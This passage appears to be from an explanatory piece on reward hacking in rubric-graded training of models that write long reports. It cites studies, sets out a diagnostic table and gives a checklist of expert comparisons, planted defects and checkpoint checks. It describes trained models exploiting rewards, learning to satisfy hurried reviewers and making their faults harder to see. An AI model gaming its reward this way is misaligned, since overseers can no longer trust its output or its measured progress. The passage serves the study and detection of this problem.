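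A developer can also repair the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write an answer that gets full marks despite a serious fault, a second confirms the fault, and a third rewrites the rubric to catch it. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the request and 74.0% for the best competing method. The paper also reports that its method gave the best results after training in 13 of 15 settings. Experts could try to cheat the rubric themselves, which may be more useful than spending the same time adding criteria to it.

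### Other reasons for poor long outputs

When a trained model writes long reports that leave out important risks and contradict themselves, the reward may be at fault, because labellers missed these defects and training reinforced them. The model may also have had too little training on long tasks, be unable to write a better report, or not have been told what the reader needed. The gap METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers could have any of these causes.

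Prompting is the easiest explanation to test. The developer gives the same model clearer instructions and asks experts whether the reports improve. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the untrained model earned 25% of the available reward by the panel's strict verdict, and 75% when its instructions included the criteria. Without the criteria, training never raised it above 38%. So the model could produce answers that met most of the criteria, but this isn't a pure test of prompting, because about half of the rubrics' weight was for stating specific facts that the instructions supplied. A fairer test would describe a good report in general terms without including those facts.

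To test whether the model can write a good report, the developer can generate many reports for one request, with clear instructions, and have experts look for a good one. If they find one, the model has the ability, and the developer can check whether that report gets the highest reward. Finding none is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because sixteen failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. Reading sixteen 10,000-word reports once also takes about 11 hours.

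Training a model to imitate good answers is another way to test whether it scores badly for lack of ability. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on good answers from the dataset that had supplied the medical rubrics. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3%, compared with 26.0% after training on the added-up rubric scores. Since the model could learn to answer that well, lack of ability does not explain its fall to 26.0%. Wen and colleagues' control supports the same conclusion for their tasks, because the models became more accurate when they were rewarded for accuracy.

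None of these experiments varied the share of long tasks in training. A developer could do so by training two copies of a model with the same reward and the same amount of computing, one mostly on short requests and the other mostly on long ones. If experts prefer the second copy's long reports, too little practice was part of the problem. If the second copy's reports earn a higher reward but experts like them less, the extra practice only taught it to exploit the reward.

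| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Labels miss defects | Experts with unlimited time reverse many training labels, and prefer an earlier version of the model although the reward has risen |
| Too little training on long tasks | More long tasks, with the same reward, improve experts' ratings |
| Lack of ability | Experts find no good report among many attempts with clear instructions |
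| Poor prompting | Clear instructions alone bring the reports up to standard |

Several explanations can be true at once. A model that has had little practice with long reports may also have learned from labels that reward polish. It makes sense to test prompting first, because that takes hours, and to leave new training runs until last.

### A checklist for the trained model

None of the training experiments described here covered a 10,000-word report or a codebase, so a developer who trains on such outputs can't assume the findings carry over and has to run the checks directly.

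1. Ask experts who had no part in the labels or the rubric to compare outputs from before and after training. They shouldn't know which is which, and they should choose the better output before they see any criteria. If the reward has risen but they prefer the older model, the policy has learned something that only the reward values. If they prefer the newer one, the improvement is probably real, provided they had enough time to find its faults.

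2. Give some of the experts much more time than the original labellers had. If the trained model wins when reviewers have 20 minutes and loses when they have four hours, it has learned to satisfy hurried readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its win rate from 60% to 45%, at a 5% significance level, the developer would need about 173 comparisons under each time limit. That comes to 750 hours, or 7.5% of a 10,000-hour budget. If the win rate doesn't change, the extra time isn't revealing hidden faults, though both groups may lack the knowledge to see them.

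3. Plant defects, first to test the reward and then to test the reviewers. Before training, delete the main recommendation from some reports and add irrelevant material to others, and include harmless paraphrases to show how much the score varies by chance. A reward that hardly changes when the recommendation disappears won't teach the model to include it. After training, put the same kinds of defect into reports by the old and the new model. If reviewers find fewer of them in the new model's reports, its way of writing is making faults harder to see.

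4. Record the length of outputs, the number of errors in each, and the number of errors per 1,000 words. If only the first two rise, the model is making more mistakes because it is writing more. If the third rises too, its individual claims have become less reliable. Then have experts compare old and new outputs of similar length. If they no longer prefer the old ones, padding was the main problem, and if they still do, a length penalty won't be enough.

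5. Save the model often during training, especially near the start, and compare the later versions with the earlier ones. In the medical experiments with added-up rubrics, appropriateness fell from 55.8% to 35.9% in the first 50 steps, while the run without dropout on the hard version of HealthBench didn't peak until about step 240. A developer who compared only the first and last versions could see an overall gain and miss a better model in between. Fifty expert comparisons of two versions, at four hours each, would take 200 hours and give a win rate accurate to within about 14 points. If experts clearly prefer an earlier version, the developer should keep that one, even though its reward is lower.
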